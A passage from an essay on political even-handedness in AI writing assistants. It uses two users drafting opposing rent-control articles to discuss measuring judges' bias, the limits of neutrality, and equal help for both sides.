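One remedy is to use judges from both sides and compare their scores. Suppose supporters of rent control give Ruth's draft 8 out of 10 and Tom's 5, while opponents give Ruth's 6 and Tom's 7. Let *g* be the true difference in quality in Ruth's favour, and let *b* be the amount by which each group's politics distorts its scores. Then

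*g* + *b* = 3 and *g* − *b* = −1

so *g* = 1 and *b* = 2. Ruth's draft is one point better, and the rest of the disagreement comes from the judges.

This assumes that the two groups are equally biased. If supporters were twice as biased as opponents, the same scores would imply a true difference of only a third of a point. A tester can estimate each group's bias separately by mixing in pairs of articles that experienced debate coaches have already matched for quality, though the coaches' own politics may affect their matching. The resulting estimate will be open to some dispute, but it should be good enough to tell a finished article from five bullet points.

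### Whether neutrality is possible

A deeper objection is that no assistant can be neutral, so a rule that demands neutrality only hides somebody's preferences. There are good arguments for this. A view that is moderate in one city may be radical in another, and the midpoint between two parties moves whenever one of them does. Wording also favors one side or another, since "rent control", "tenant protection" and "price controls" can all describe the same law. Silence isn't neutral either, as the consultation example shows.

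Measuring political bias involves the same difficulty. Timoneda cites 2026 research by Barmettler in which most models leaned left on political questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. Whether those models are biased depends on which test one takes as the standard.

The argument is right about positions but weaker when applied to help. We can check whether Ruth and Tom got comparable drafts without locating the neutral point on housing, because we are comparing two users of the same assistant. If one gets a finished article and the other gets an outline, the help is unequal wherever the neutral point lies. Testers still have to make some choices, such as which pairs of requests to test and how to word them. They can reduce the influence of these choices by having supporters and opponents write the requests for their own side, though the pairs will then match less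 exactly.

Somebody also has to decide which subjects count as contested. For public votes, a simple rule is that the assistant gives both sides full help with any question on the ballot. This rule would include some badly informed campaigns and leave out disputes that never reach a ballot, but anyone can apply it and get the same answer without relying on a company's opinion.

An assistant can't be perfectly neutral, but that doesn't justify large, avoidable differences in its willingness to help. Exam boards, for example, hide candidates' names to reduce bias even though they can't mark essays with perfect consistency.

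### What Ruth and Tom would get

An assistant that followed all these rules would still give Ruth and Tom each a finished 800-word article with a headline, developed arguments and a closing appeal. Ruth's might argue that a sudden rent increase can force a family out of its neighbourhood and that stability is worth some sacrifice. Tom's might argue that rent limits discourage building and lead landlords to neglect repairs, so that protecting current tenants harms future ones. Neither article would contain qualifications that Ruth or Tom hadn't requested.

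The assistant would check the facts in both drafts against the same standard and tell Ruth or Tom if a figure they had supplied wasn't supported by the evidence. It could use Tom's years as a builder and Ruth's experience as a tenant to make the articles more personal, but neither person's politics would affect how well it wrote. Below each draft, it would add one line offering to list the strongest objections.

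If two users asked an assistant following these rules how they should vote, it would give both the same account of the arguments and separate the empirical disputes from the questions of values. If they were typing in an editor, it wouldn't complete "Rent control would" until they had indicated what they wanted the sentence to claim.

If Tom asked for an invented quotation from a named city councillor, the assistant would openly decline that part, write the rest of the article in full, and suggest a real statement by the councillor if it could find one. Ruth would get the same reply if she asked for an invented quotation from a landlord.
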